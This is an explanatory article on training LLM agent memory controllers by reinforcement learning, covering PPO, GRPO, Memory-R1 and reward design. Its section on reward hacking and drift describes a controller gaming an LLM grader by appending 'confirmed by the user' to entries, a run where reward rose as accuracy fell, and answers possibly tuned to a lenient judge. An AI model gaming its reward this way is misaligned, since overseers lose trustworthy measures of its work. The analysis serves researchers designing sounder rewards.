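# Reinforcement learning of memory controllers for LLM agents: what is optimised, how format and task rewards are combined, and where the reward design can mislead

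## Memory controllers and how policy-gradient training changes them

A language-model agent is a program that carries out a task by repeatedly calling a large language model (LLM). Each call gives the model instructions, the recent conversation and any tool results. These must all fit in the context window, which is the limited amount of text the model can process at once. Text outside the window does not affect the next output, so many agents keep notes in a memory bank of short text entries, and the program copies relevant entries back into the window. The memory controller is the component that decides which entries to write, change or remove. Since 2025 researchers have trained memory controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward usually depends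 on whether the agent can later answer questions from its notes, and often includes further terms for valid format, short length or good content.

The simplest alternative to a memory bank is to keep everything in the context window. Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *MEM1*, identify three problems with this: computation and hardware memory use grow with the text, models handle conversations longer than their training data less well, and irrelevant material makes them worse at using the relevant part. In *MemAgent*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested an open-weight model with a nominal window of one million tokens (words or pieces of words) on questions about documents of increasing length. It answered 60% correctly at 7,000 tokens, 37.5% at 224,000 and none at 896,000. Newer models may stay accurate at greater lengths, but a wide window doesn't help an agent that starts every session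 with an empty one. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, gives the example of a debugging assistant that retries on Monday a fix that crashed the build on Friday.

### From a message to a later answer

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) divides the work of a memory system into formation, evolution and retrieval. In formation, a model called the memory extractor turns new dialogue or documents into candidate entries. In evolution, the controller reconciles those candidates with what the bank already holds. In retrieval, the system supplies entries to the answer model, which uses them to answer questions. In some systems one model does several of these jobs. The evolution step separates agent memory from ordinary retrieval-augmented generation, where a model looks things up in a collection it does not edit.

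*Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how the parts work with an example from LoCoMo, a benchmark of long two-person conversations with questions attached. Andrew tells Audrey that he adopted a dog named Buddy from a shelter, and later tells her about another dog, named Scout. The extractor reduces the later message to a short statement of fact. The program searches the bank for the entries most similar to that fact and finds the ones about Buddy. The controller receives the new fact and these entries, then outputs a memory operation: ADD creates an entry, UPDATE rewrites one, DELETE removes one, and NOOP changes nothing. The program carries out the operation. When the system is asked much later how many dogs Andrew has, the program retrieves 60 entries, 30 for each speaker, and places them in a prompt with the question. The answer model picks out the useful entries and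 replies.

The untrained controller in this example was an ordinary LLM whose written instructions told it to delete entries that a new fact contradicts. It deleted the entry about Buddy's adoption and one about Andrew's walks with Buddy, then added one for Scout. In effect, it treated the second dog as a correction of the first, and no answer model could infer from the resulting memory bank that there were two dogs. The trained controller issued a single UPDATE, which added "and later adopted another dog named Scout" to the end of the adoption entry and left the entry about the walks unchanged.

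Deleting the entry about Buddy raised no error message. The loss shows up only when someone asks a question that depends on that entry, perhaps weeks later, and by then the controller may have made hundreds of other changes to the memory bank.

### Why reinforcement learning

Du distinguishes three ways to control a memory bank. A programmer can write fixed rules, such as removing records after a certain number of days. A prompted LLM can make the decisions, as with the untrained controller above. The third way is to shape those decisions through training.

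The most direct form of training would be supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce labelled examples of correct operations. Yan and colleagues consider it impractical to label every operation. An annotator would have to know the contents of the memory bank and guess at future questions. Often, more than one operation is correct. For the Scout message, an UPDATE works, but so does an ADD that leaves Buddy alone, and labelling only one as correct treats the other as wrong. Each operation also changes the bank that the next one acts on, so labels written for one history no longer fit once the controller departs from it. A stronger model can write the examples instead, and Yan and colleagues trained one such imitator for comparison, but an imitator also copies the stronger model's mistakes.

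Questions with known answers are much easier to find, and LoCoMo already contains them. Reinforcement learning can use them directly by letting the controller act, putting the question to the answer model, and scoring the reply.

Three systems from 2025 established the approach. MEM1 trained an agent to rewrite one compact internal state at every turn and discard the rest. MemAgent trained a model to read a long document in chunks and overwrite a fixed-length memory after each one. Memory-R1 then applied reinforcement learning to explicit operations on a bank of separate entries, giving a reward when a later answer was exactly correct.

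By October 2026, *Memory Type Varies* (2026) had summarised the literature as finding that learned controllers consistently outperform fixed rules on LoCoMo and two similar benchmarks. This is encouraging, but these benchmarks largely test the skill that the reward trains, which is answering questions about past conversations. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) describes a system that keeps the LLM frozen and trains a small separate controller from task feedback while the agent runs. Memory-R1 and its closest relatives instead use policy gradients to change the weights of the LLM that issues the memory operations.

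### Policy gradients and PPO

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. Here the policy is the LLM, and an action is a piece of output, such as an UPDATE with its new wording. One complete sampled attempt, from input to reward, is a rollout. A policy-gradient method samples rollouts, scores them, and adjusts the model's weights so that actions with better-than-expected results become more probable and the others less. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, write the adjustment as the average over sampled actions of

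∇ log π(a | s) × A

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the model gives action a in situation s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move the weights to raise it. The advantage A is how much better the result was than expected, which can be calculated without knowing the correct action in advance. The update raises the action's probability when A is positive and lowers it when A is negative, with a stronger effect the further A is from zero.

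The plain version has a practical weakness. Sampling is expensive, so trainers want to take several steps on the same batch, and doing so often changes the policy far too much. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the method in that paper, limits the change. It takes the ratio ρ between an action's present probability and its probability at the time of sampling, and maximises

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

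where "clip" cuts ρ off at the two limits and ε is typically 0.2. Suppose an UPDATE had probability 0.10 when the model produced it, and then earned a positive advantage. The objective rises until the probability reaches 0.12 and is flat from there on, so this batch offers no further gain from raising it. For an action with a negative advantage the corresponding limit is 0.08. If the weights have moved the wrong way, and a good action has become less probable, the minimum selects the unclipped term and the full correction remains.

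Schulman and colleagues tested the limit on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The average score was 0.82 with ε at 0.2, and −0.39, worse than random, with no limit. Those experiments trained small networks to move simulated limbs, which is very different from training an LLM to edit notes, but the clipped objective was carried over to language models largely unchanged.

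PPO also needs an expected reward to measure advantages against, so it trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) notes that in LLM training the value model is typically about as large as the policy, which adds substantial memory and computation. The value model is also hard to train, because it must make a prediction at every token, while usually only the last token of an output receives a reward. This prediction looks especially difficult for a memory controller, because the value model has to estimate from a partly built memory bank whether an unseen question will be answered correctly. MEM1 still used PPO, and Zhou and colleagues preferred it because its token-by-token advantages made training more stable.

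### GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced for mathematical reasoning, dispenses with the value model. Instead of predicting a reward, it samples several outputs for the same input and compares them with one another. For a memory controller, the input is one new fact with its retrieved entries, and the group consists of G different attempts to handle it. Each attempt leads to its own version of the bank and its own reward rᵢ. The advantage of attempt i is

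Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token in that attempt receives the same advantage.

In a group of four attempts at the Scout message, one might update the Buddy entry and lead to the right answer about how many dogs Andrew has, while the other three delete the entry and lead to a wrong answer. The rewards are then 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25, so the deviations from the mean are 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. The average squared deviation is 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433. Dividing each deviation by the standard deviation gives the successful attempt an advantage of +1.73 and each failed attempt −0.58. The advantages in a group always sum to zero.

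| Correct attempts out of 4 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.433 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | – |

*OR Else* (2026) notes that the exact figures depend on how the standard deviation is calculated. Dividing the summed squared deviations by three instead of four, as statisticians do when estimating from a sample, gives a standard deviation of 0.5 and advantages of +1.5 and −0.5. Implementations also add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when all rewards are equal.

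The top and bottom rows of the table show that case. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, each reward equals the mean, so each advantage is zero and the rewards don't change the weights. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove that, for right-or-wrong rewards with k successes among G attempts, the update equals the standard deviation of the rewards, √(k(G − k))/G, multiplied by the difference between the average gradient directions of the successes and the failures. Other things being equal, an even split therefore produces the strongest signal.

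Unanimous groups are common. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of G attempts is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a task that the model solves 5% of the time, this probability is 81% with groups of four and 66% with groups of eight. Using about 215,000 mathematics problems with recorded success rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of wasted groups at 44% for a group size of eight. *DAPO* (2025), a modified version of GRPO, keeps sampling until the batch is full of groups that contain both successes and failures. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs, Verma (2026) says the variance within groups is among the first things to check when reward is stuck at zero.

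In memory training, all the attempts can also earn the same reward because the question may not depend on the operation. Suppose the question after the Scout message is "What is the name of Andrew's newest dog?" The attempt that updates the Buddy entry and the three that delete it all lead to the answer "Scout" and earn 1, so the deletion of Buddy goes uncorrected. If the extractor has missed the name, all four earn 0, and again the controller learns nothing from the comparison. The choice of questions therefore largely determines which operations are trained.

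Dividing by the standard deviation is the most disputed part of the formula. It enlarges the advantages in nearly unanimous groups, which gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. Some trainers omit the division, as in the Dr. GRPO variant, and the group of four then has advantages of +0.75 and −0.25. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a drawback of this: hard questions with only a few correct attempts count for less, and those may be the ones worth learning from. Yu and colleagues omitted the division in MemAgent, while Memory-R1 kept it, so two memory systems with "GRPO-style" training can weight the same successes differently.

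After computing the advantages, GRPO updates the weights using PPO's clipped objective, applied token by token. On the first step after sampling, the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one is exactly 1, so the clip has no effect. The clip can affect updates once the trainer takes more steps on the same rollouts.

There is often one more term, a penalty on the distance from a reference model, which is usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and *DeepSeekMath* estimates it at each token as

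π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1

where π_ref is the reference model's probability for the token and π is the trained model's. The result is zero where the two agree and positive everywhere else. If training has doubled a token's probability from 0.25 to 0.50, the term is 0.19, and *DeepSeekMath* multiplied it by 0.04 before subtracting it from the objective. The clip restrains movement away from the policy that produced the current batch, whereas the KL penalty restrains the total distance travelled since the start. For a controller this cuts both ways. The penalty helps to preserve fluent, well-formed output, and it also pulls the model back towards its old habits, the needless deletions among them. It is optional: *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), on mathematical reasoning with tools, leaves it out, while the objective that Yan and colleagues give for Memory-R1 includes it.

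Training raises the probability of whatever text came before a correct answer, in similar contexts. It contains no rule that a second dog is compatible with a first. In the group of four, the advantage of +1.73 applies to every token of the successful attempt, so training reinforces both the choice of UPDATE and the exact wording of the new entry, including any omissions.

### Reward hacking and drift

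Training rewards correct answers to later questions, which are only a proxy for good memory. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, in which optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. Later papers define the term differently. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) applies it when a policy's true reward is lower than that of the base policy. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) applies it whenever the proxy greatly overestimates the true value of an action.

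For memory controllers, reward hacking can be defined simply as earning a high reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. For example, if a second LLM grades stored entries for accuracy, the controller could learn to end each entry with "confirmed by the user", which raises the grades without making the entries more accurate. The reward curve alone does not reveal this problem. Verma reports a run in which reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

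Drift is a different failure, in which the controller earns the reward as its designers intended, but the reward covers only part of good memory, and the rest gets worse or never improves. Du lists five aims for a memory system: utility (whether memory improves task results), efficiency, adaptivity to new feedback, faithfulness (whether the records are accurate and current), and governance, which includes privacy and deletion requests. A reward for correct answers measures utility, but it measures faithfulness only for the facts that the questions touch, and it gives no credit for honouring a deletion request.

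Even the traces that Memory-R1 presents as successes contain small errors that an answer-based reward can leave uncorrected. In one, the untrained controller recorded that Andrew chose the name Scout because it suited the dog's adventurous spirit, but the trained controller's update dropped the reason. In another, Joanna says that she would love to have turtles but is allergic to them and to cockroaches. The untrained controller deleted the entry about her fondness for turtles and the trained one kept it, which is a real improvement. But the trained controller also wrote that she is allergic to most reptiles, "including turtles and cockroaches", and then repeated both allergies in the next sentence. This memory bank still supports the right answer to whether Joanna can keep a turtle, so a reward for that answer would not penalise the repetition or the listing of cockroaches as reptiles. Two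 traces are far too few to show that training caused these errors.

The formal definitions do not separate hacking from drift. If "true reward" means everything a user could want from a memory, drift counts as reward hacking under the definition in *Correlated Proxies* when it leaves the controller worse overall than before training. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. A designer can address hacking by tightening the check that the controller has learned to satisfy through a shortcut. A tighter check on the same quantity does not help with drift, so the designer has to ask a wider range of questions or measure something else as well.

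Neither remedy can be complete. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. They show that, across all stochastic policies, a proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward can be unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant, and a constant reward is useless for training. A designer therefore has to work out which failures a particular reward leaves unpenalised, and how likely training is to find them.

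## Using later answers to score what was stored

The reward for later answers, called the task reward, takes four steps to compute, shown here for Andrew's message about his second dog:

1. The controller outputs an operation, and the program applies it to the memory bank.
2. The program takes a question with a known answer, such as how many dogs Andrew has, and retrieves the entries in the new bank that are most similar to it.
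3. The answer model reads the question and those entries, then replies. Its weights stay fixed, so it cannot improve in ways that the controller would get credit for.
4. A scoring rule compares the reply with the reference answer and returns a number, which GRPO compares with the numbers from the other attempts in the group.

Training therefore maximises the average of

score( answer(q, retrieve(q, M′)), a* )

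where M′ is the bank after the controller's operations, q is the question and a* is the reference answer. The controller influences only M′, but its reward depends on everything else in the expression. It learns to write notes that are useful to this retriever and this answer model, for these questions, under this scoring rule.

Memory-R1 retrieves 30 entries per speaker, so an accurate entry that ranks 31st gets no credit, just like an entry the controller never wrote. *Uni-Mem* (2026) describes a way to distinguish these cases. When an answer is wrong, the program reruns the question with the entries indexed to the required evidence. If the second answer is also wrong, the stored entries were at fault. If it is right, the stored entries were adequate and the search failed, so the storing steps get credit and the search gets zero.

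A right answer can also come from bad notes. *AWM* (2026) studies agents that keep working notes as they read long documents and answer questions about them. If only the final answer is rewarded, a right answer earns the same reward whether the notes were useful or useless. *AWM* therefore has a fixed reader model answer from the notes alone and rewards that answer too, while still ranking a right final answer with poor notes above a wrong one with good notes. Memory-R1's answer model sees only the question and the retrieved entries, which makes this problem less likely, but it can still guess. One LoCoMo question is whether John lives close to a beach or the mountains, and a guess will be right about half the time.

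### How Memory-R1 applies the reward

Memory-R1 adds very little to this procedure. It adapts its controller prompt from Mem0, a memory system in which an untrained LLM chooses among the same four operations. In the prompt's examples, the controller should update "User likes to play cricket" when the new fact is "Loves to play cricket with friends", because the new version has more detail. It should not replace "Likes cheese pizza" with "Loves cheese pizza", because they mean the same thing. If the bank contains "Loves cheese pizza" and the new fact is "Dislikes cheese pizza", the controller should delete the entry. The example output does not add the new fact, so the bank has no record of the dislike.

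The exact-match reward is 1 if the answer model's reply is identical to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Yan and colleagues first train the controller while the answer model stays fixed, then train the answer model with the same reward on banks built by the trained controller. Training both at once would make it unclear which had caused a success or failure. The answer model receives 60 entries and learns to list the useful ones before it replies, a step they call memory distillation. Its prompt asks for an answer of "less than 5-6 words".

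The paper describes the controller's training examples in two ways. In the main text, each example pairs one new dialogue turn with a memory bank that GPT-4o-mini has built from earlier turns, so the reward follows a single operation. In the pseudocode, the controller starts with an empty bank and processes a series of turns before the question arrives, so one reward covers many operations. A controller trained in the first way learns to edit a memory bank built by another model, but in use it will edit one it has built itself.

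All the training questions come from LoCoMo. Yan and colleagues left out the adversarial questions, which have no reference answers, and divided the rest into 152 for training, 81 for validation and 1,307 for testing. They re-implemented four existing systems on the same two base models: Zep, A-Mem, Mem0 and LoCoMo's own method of searching chunks of the dialogue. A fifth system, Memory-SFT, has the same design and training data as Memory-R1 but is trained to imitate examples from GPT-5.

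In the results below, F1 and BLEU-1 measure word overlap between a reply and the reference answer, and the judge score is the percentage of replies that a judge model marked correct. Parts of the paper's text swap the F1 and BLEU-1 labels, so the figures here follow its main results table.

| Method | LLaMA-3.1-8B: F1 | BLEU-1 | Judge | Qwen-2.5-7B: F1 | BLEU-1 | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
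| LoCoMo (search only) | 11.41 | 8.71 | 13.62 | 8.97 | 7.27 | 12.17 |
| Zep | 22.60 | 15.05 | 42.80 | 23.22 | 18.78 | 38.99 |
| A-Mem | 29.20 | 24.40 | 44.76 | 26.08 | 21.78 | 40.78 |
| Mem0 | 30.41 | 22.22 | 45.68 | 30.61 | 23.55 | 53.30 |
| Memory-SFT | 42.81 | 32.98 | 58.76 | 39.51 | 30.84 | 61.13 |
| Memory-R1, PPO | 41.05 | 32.91 | 57.54 | 41.72 | 33.70 | 59.53 |
| Memory-R1, GRPO | 45.02 | 37.51 | 62.74 | 43.14 | 36.44 | 61.51 |

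On LLaMA, the GRPO version beats Mem0 by 14.6 points of F1 and 17.1 points of judge score, a large gain from 152 questions. Its lead over imitation is much smaller, at 2.2 points of F1 and 4.0 of judge score. On Qwen, the lead in judge score is 0.4 points, which could easily be noise, and the PPO version on LLaMA is behind imitation on all three measures. Most of the improvement over Mem0 therefore seems to come from training on this task, regardless of the method.

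Memory-R1 also improved results on LongMemEval, a benchmark of user-assistant chats that it was not trained on. With LLaMA, F1 rose from 31.3 to 45.2 and the judge score from 44.2 to 55.4.

### How much of the gain comes from the controller

These results are for whole systems. As *DeltaMem* (2026) points out, Memory-R1 trains both its answer model and one part of its memory system directly on LoCoMo, so its lead over Mem0 is not a measure of better notes alone. Yan and colleagues' experiments with individual parts on LLaMA allow a rough separation:

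| Controller | Answer model | F1 | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Untrained | 26.73 | 47.82 |
| GRPO | Untrained | 33.05 | 59.91 |
| GRPO | GRPO | 45.02 | 62.74 |

The paper describes the first row only as the score of the untrained answer model, but the controller in that run was presumably untrained too, since the second row is higher. If so, training the controller added 6.3 points of F1, and training the answer model added another 12.0. On the judge scores, the controller's training added more (12.1 points) than the answer model's (2.8). *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) attributes a similar gain in F1, roughly 7.5 points, to Memory-R1's trained controller.

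The answer model probably learned mostly to phrase its replies like LoCoMo's answers, which raises F1 a great deal but barely changes the score from a judge that accepts any wording. The better notes, by contrast, let the answer model get more of the facts right.

Training the answer model can help more when the memory bank is better, so the gains from improving each are not additive. This training raised word-overlap scores by 10 to 11 points when LLaMA managed the memory, and by 18 to 20 points when the stronger GPT-4o-mini did.

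*Memory-R2* (Yan, Bahloul and colleagues, 2026) separates the two more cleanly. It trains the extractor and controller together, as one model with two prompts, and uses GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open-weight model, as the fixed answer model. A weaker answer model would add noise to the reward by getting more questions wrong for reasons unrelated to the memory. Training the extractor and controller raised F1 from 30.6 to 49.7. When an untrained 7B model answered from the memory instead, F1 still rose from 26.4 to 45.2, so the notes also helped a model that had not been used to score them. Training this smaller answer model as well raised F1 by about 5 more points, to 50.6.

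On the memory side, the controller mattered more than the extractor. Training only the controller gave an F1 of 45.3, while training only the extractor gave 28.3, slightly below the untrained system. Memory-R2 also changed the reward and the training method, so its results could differ from Memory-R1's for several reasons. Still, both sets of experiments suggest that a task reward can improve the notes themselves.

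### Exact match, word overlap and judges

F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. As *Memory in the LLM Era* (2026) sets out, precision P is the share of the reply's words that also occur in the reference answer, recall R is the share of the reference answer's words that occur in the reply, and

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The table below applies the rules to the question about where John lives, with "beach" as the reference answer. The F1 column ignores "a", "an" and "the", as Memory-R2 does. The last column gives the likely verdict of a judge following Memory-R1's instructions to "be generous" and accept a reply that "touches on the same topic" as the reference.

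| Reply | Exact match | F1 | Generous judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| beach | 1 | 1.00 | correct |
| near the beach | 0 | 0.67 | correct |
| beach or mountains | 0 | 0.50 | possibly correct |
| mountains | 0 | 0 | wrong |

An answer model that can't tell which of two places is correct can expect a score of 0.5 from a random guess under either exact match or F1. Naming both places scores 0 under exact match and 0.5 under F1, so hedging doesn't raise its expected score under either rule. A lenient judge, however, might give full marks for naming both.

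Word overlap is sensitive to the style of an answer. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-4o-mini answered LoCoMo questions with the whole conversation in its context window, under three answering prompts. Its F1 was 18.7, 36.1 or 52.9 depending on the prompt, and was highest with the prompt that asked for terse answers. This 34-point range is more than twice Memory-R1's lead over Mem0. To reduce the problem, *Memory in the LLM Era* shortens every system's replies by the same procedure before computing F1. The choice of measure can also change which memory system looks better. In *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026), SimpleMem had a higher F1 than A-Mem on LoCoMo but a poor judge score.

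Judges agree with people more closely than F1 or BLEU-1 does. In *REMem* (2026), people checked 100 LoCoMo answers and agreed with the judge on 93 of them. The correlation with human verdicts was 0.83 for the judge, 0.55 for F1 and 0.42 for BLEU-1. In five of its seven errors, the judge accepted wrong answers that had incomplete lists or mistakes about time. A lenient judge prompt can reverse the ranking of methods, according to *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems*. Judge scores from different papers are hard to compare for similar reasons. For example, *Uni-Mem* lists Memory-R2 with GPT-OSS at 77.87 on LoCoMo under its own test procedure, while Yan, Bahloul and colleagues report 87.10.

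Memory-R1 directly compares two of these rules as rewards, though only for training the answer model. With exact match as the reward, the answer model reached an F1 of 41.05 and a judge score of 57.54. With a judge's verdict as the reward, F1 fell to 33.69, the judge score rose to 63.58, and the answers were longer and more descriptive. One extra word loses the whole reward under exact match, but a judge does not penalise extra words, and each one is another chance to include the content that the judge rewards.

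Whether this counts as gaming depends on which score one looks at. The fall in F1 is mostly a mismatch between measures. "John lives close to the beach" has an F1 of only 0.33 against "beach", though it would satisfy someone who asked the question. The 6-point rise in judge score is harder to interpret, because a judge supplied both the reward and the test score. Some of the longer answers may be more accurate. But the judge rejected 42% of the exact-match model's replies, and if vaguer wording led it to accept one in seven of those without making them more accurate, that would account for the whole gain. The errors in *REMem* show that judges do make mistakes in this direction. Settling the matter would require people to read a sample of replies from both models.

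Exact match can mislead in the opposite way, by rewarding a change of style that looks like progress. In Memory-R1's extended results, GRPO training raised the F1 of Qwen-2.5-7B on LoCoMo from 29.4 to 41.3, while the judge score fell from 58.4 to 57.5. On LongMemEval, PPO training raised the same model's F1 from 35.5 to 40.3, while its judge score fell from 53.2 to 47.4. The 3B and 14B Qwen models improved on both measures, so an exact-match reward does not always lower the judge score.

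Memory-R2 has a similar discrepancy. Its 7B answer model, trained with F1 as the reward, scores higher than the 120B model on F1 (50.60 vs. 49.67) but lower on judge score (80.99 vs. 87.10). The judge scores suggest that the small model mainly learned the expected style, though Yan, Bahloul and colleagues take the F1 result as a sign that targeted training matters more than model size.

The scoring rule evaluates a controller through the answer model's replies. If the answer model tends to copy phrases from the notes and the reference answer is "beach", exact match will favour an entry that says "beach" over an equally accurate one that says "coast". Memory-R1 compares rewards but does not establish how strong this effect is or how a judge reward would affect the notes.

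### When every attempt earns the same reward

Exact match scores each answer as either right or wrong, so it can produce many groups in which every attempt gets the same reward, and GRPO learns nothing from these. The table gives their share, p^G + (1 − p)^G, for several success rates p and group sizes G. At p = 0.1, increasing the group size from four attempts to eight cuts that share from 66% to 43%.

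| Chance of success per attempt | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 88% |
| 1% | 96% | 92% | 28% |
| 10% | 66% | 43% | under 0.001% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | practically 0 |

Here p is the success rate on one input. Averaging over many inputs can make the training signal look much stronger than it is. If the model always succeeds on half the questions and always fails on the other half, the average is 50%, but every group is wasted.

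He and colleagues encountered an extreme case in a single-GPU study. They built the memory banks by fixed rules and trained only the answer model, a version of Qwen-2.5-7B, with groups of four because larger groups would not fit on the GPU. Under exact match, the task reward stayed at zero throughout a run of several hundred steps, so the model could earn only a format reward of up to 0.2 for using the right tags. They then kept the format term but replaced exact match with F1, which gave the model a task reward it could learn from. By the fifth step, the average task reward was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.03.

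He et al. blame the small groups, and contrast them with groups of about 128 in Memory-R1. However, Yan et al. give 128 as the total batch size and don't state a group size in their implementation details. Larger groups might not have helped much anyway. Even if each of the 300 steps used only one group of four, that would be 1,200 attempts without an exact match, which suggests a success rate below about 0.25%. At that rate, 73% of groups of 128 would still contain no exact match.

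The wording of the replies seems a more likely cause. For a question in the study about which music streaming service the user has been using, the reference answer is "Spotify". Even after training with the F1 reward, one model replied, "You have been using Spotify lately to listen to indie and alternative rock music." A judge gave this 5 out of 5, but its exact-match score is 0, and its F1 score is 0.13 because only one of its 14 words is in the reference answer. The study's prompt specified a concise answer without setting a limit, whereas Memory-R1's specifies no more than a few words. A stricter prompt might have made exact match usable even with groups of four.

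F1 restored the signal, but scores on the test questions improved only slightly. The untrained model had an F1 of 0.119 on LoCoMo, and the best trained model, which was also trained on LongMemEval questions, reached 0.131. The 0.131 figure is doubtful because the same model's scores by question type average only 0.120.

A continuous reward can also train the model on differences that don't matter. Suppose four replies all correctly name Spotify, in 13, 14, 14 and 15 words. Their F1 scores are nearly equal, at 0.143, 0.133, 0.133 and 0.125. But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is only 0.006, so the shortest reply gets an advantage of +1.46 and the longest −1.37. That gap is about as large as the one between right and wrong answers in an ordinary group, and in effect it trains the model to leave out a word.

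When F1 is used to train the controller, a small change in the answer model's wording can raise or lower the reward for a memory operation. Memory-R2 reduces this noise by averaging F1 over all the questions whose evidence comes from the same session. The average still favours short replies, so if terse notes lead the answer model to reply more tersely, training encourages the controller to write terse notes.

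## Combining the format reward with the task reward

A task reward can reflect only the operations that the program carries out. The controller outputs text, which the program has to turn into a change to the memory bank. For Andrew's message about Scout, the program might require an object in JSON, a common text format for structured data, with the operation, the number of the entry to change and the new wording. If the controller leaves out a bracket, writes MODIFY where the program accepts only UPDATE, or gives the number of an entry that doesn't exist, the bank stays the same, even if the new wording is sensible. The controller earns a format reward for producing output that the program can use.

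Format checks vary in thoroughness. The simplest look for tags, such as one pair around the model's reasoning and another around its operation. Others test whether the text parses as JSON, whether the required fields are present, and whether the program defines the named operation. The most thorough check is to run the operation, which also catches references to missing entries. Ordinary code can do all of this exactly and with little compute, without a judge model. But none of these checks examines the content, so a well-formed entry stating that Andrew has two cats passes whether or not he does.

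Format checks matter most for small models, and trained controllers are usually small because an agent calls them after every session or chunk of text. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested two Qwen2.5-Instruct models on a tool-calling benchmark that required separate tags for reasoning, tool calls and the reply. Before training, the model with 1.5 billion parameters got the format right 4.74% of the time, and the one with 3 billion got it right 58.37% of the time. GRPO training with a format reward raised these figures to 76% and 82%.

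### Sum, small bonus and gate

Wang, Takanobu and colleagues (2025), in *Mem-α*, add the format reward to the others at full weight. Their controller reads a long text in chunks and maintains three types of memory. Core memory is a single paragraph of at most 512 tokens that the answer model always sees, semantic memory is a list of facts, and episodic memory is a list of events with timestamps. The base model is Qwen3-4B. Its 562 training examples come from eight datasets, which test recall of documents and conversations, classification from labelled sentences, and summaries of book chapters. The reward for the calls at step t is

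r_t = r₁ + r₂,t + βr₃ + γr₄,t

where

- r₁ is the score on questions that a frozen model answers from the final memory
- r₂,t is the share of the calls at step t that run without error
- r₃ is 1 minus the length of the memory divided by the length of the source text
- r₄,t is the share of the operations at step t that a judge model accepts as valid for their type of memory.

The main results use β = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, although one passage of the paper gives γ as 1. Wang and colleagues kept the weight of r₂ at 1 throughout because memory updates depend on successful calls. r₂ is the share of calls that succeed, so a step with four calls still scores 0.75 if one fails. With this reward, the average score on seven validation datasets rose from 0.389 to 0.642, though that is the effect of all four terms together.

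They also tried the larger Qwen3-8B, but it was evidently no better at following the format. It kept writing "semantic_memory" where the program accepted only "semantic". They changed the program to accept the longer name, but the 8B model still earned less reward than the 4B one, so they dropped it.

Other memory systems use similar sums. *Fine-Mem* (2026) also leaves the format term unweighted, but weights its terms for compression and for questions about individual chunks. In *When to Memorize and When to Stop* (2026), an agent that reads long texts receives equally weighted rewards for its answer, for stopping at the right point and for format. The format reward is 1 only if every turn is correctly formatted, which is far stricter than rewarding the share of correct turns. If a model has a 95% chance of formatting each turn correctly, and errors are independent, it completes 20 turns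 without an error in only 36% of attempts.

Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *MemHarness*, make the format reward a small bonus. Their agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, does simulated household tasks and online shopping. It learns to adapt retrieved memories to its present situation before acting, so the training concerns the use of a memory bank more than its upkeep. The reward for a whole attempt is

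R = R_outcome + 0.1 × R_format

The outcome reward is 10 for success and 0 for failure. The format score runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to three criteria: exactly one block of reasoning and one action at each step, between one and five memory retrievals per episode, and output entirely in English. In the combined reward, success counts 100 times as much as perfect format. The retrieval criterion goes beyond syntax because it prescribes how often the agent should consult its memory.

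Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MemBuilder*, multiply instead of adding. They train Qwen3-4B-Instruct to manage four types of memory: the three used in Mem-α, and a procedural memory for routines and step-by-step instructions. The training data are 100 dialogues from LongMemEval, half for supervised fine-tuning and half for reinforcement learning. The reward is

r = 1[valid] × r_task × (1 − λℓ)

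The first factor is a gate that equals 1 if the JSON is well formed, the operation exists for that type of memory, all required fields are present, and any entry the operation refers to is in the bank. If any of these checks fails, even because of a missing bracket, the gate and the whole reward are 0. The task reward is the share of questions about a session that an answer model gets right, and ℓ is a length penalty between 0 and 1. With λ at 0.8, the heaviest length penalty removes 80% of the task reward.

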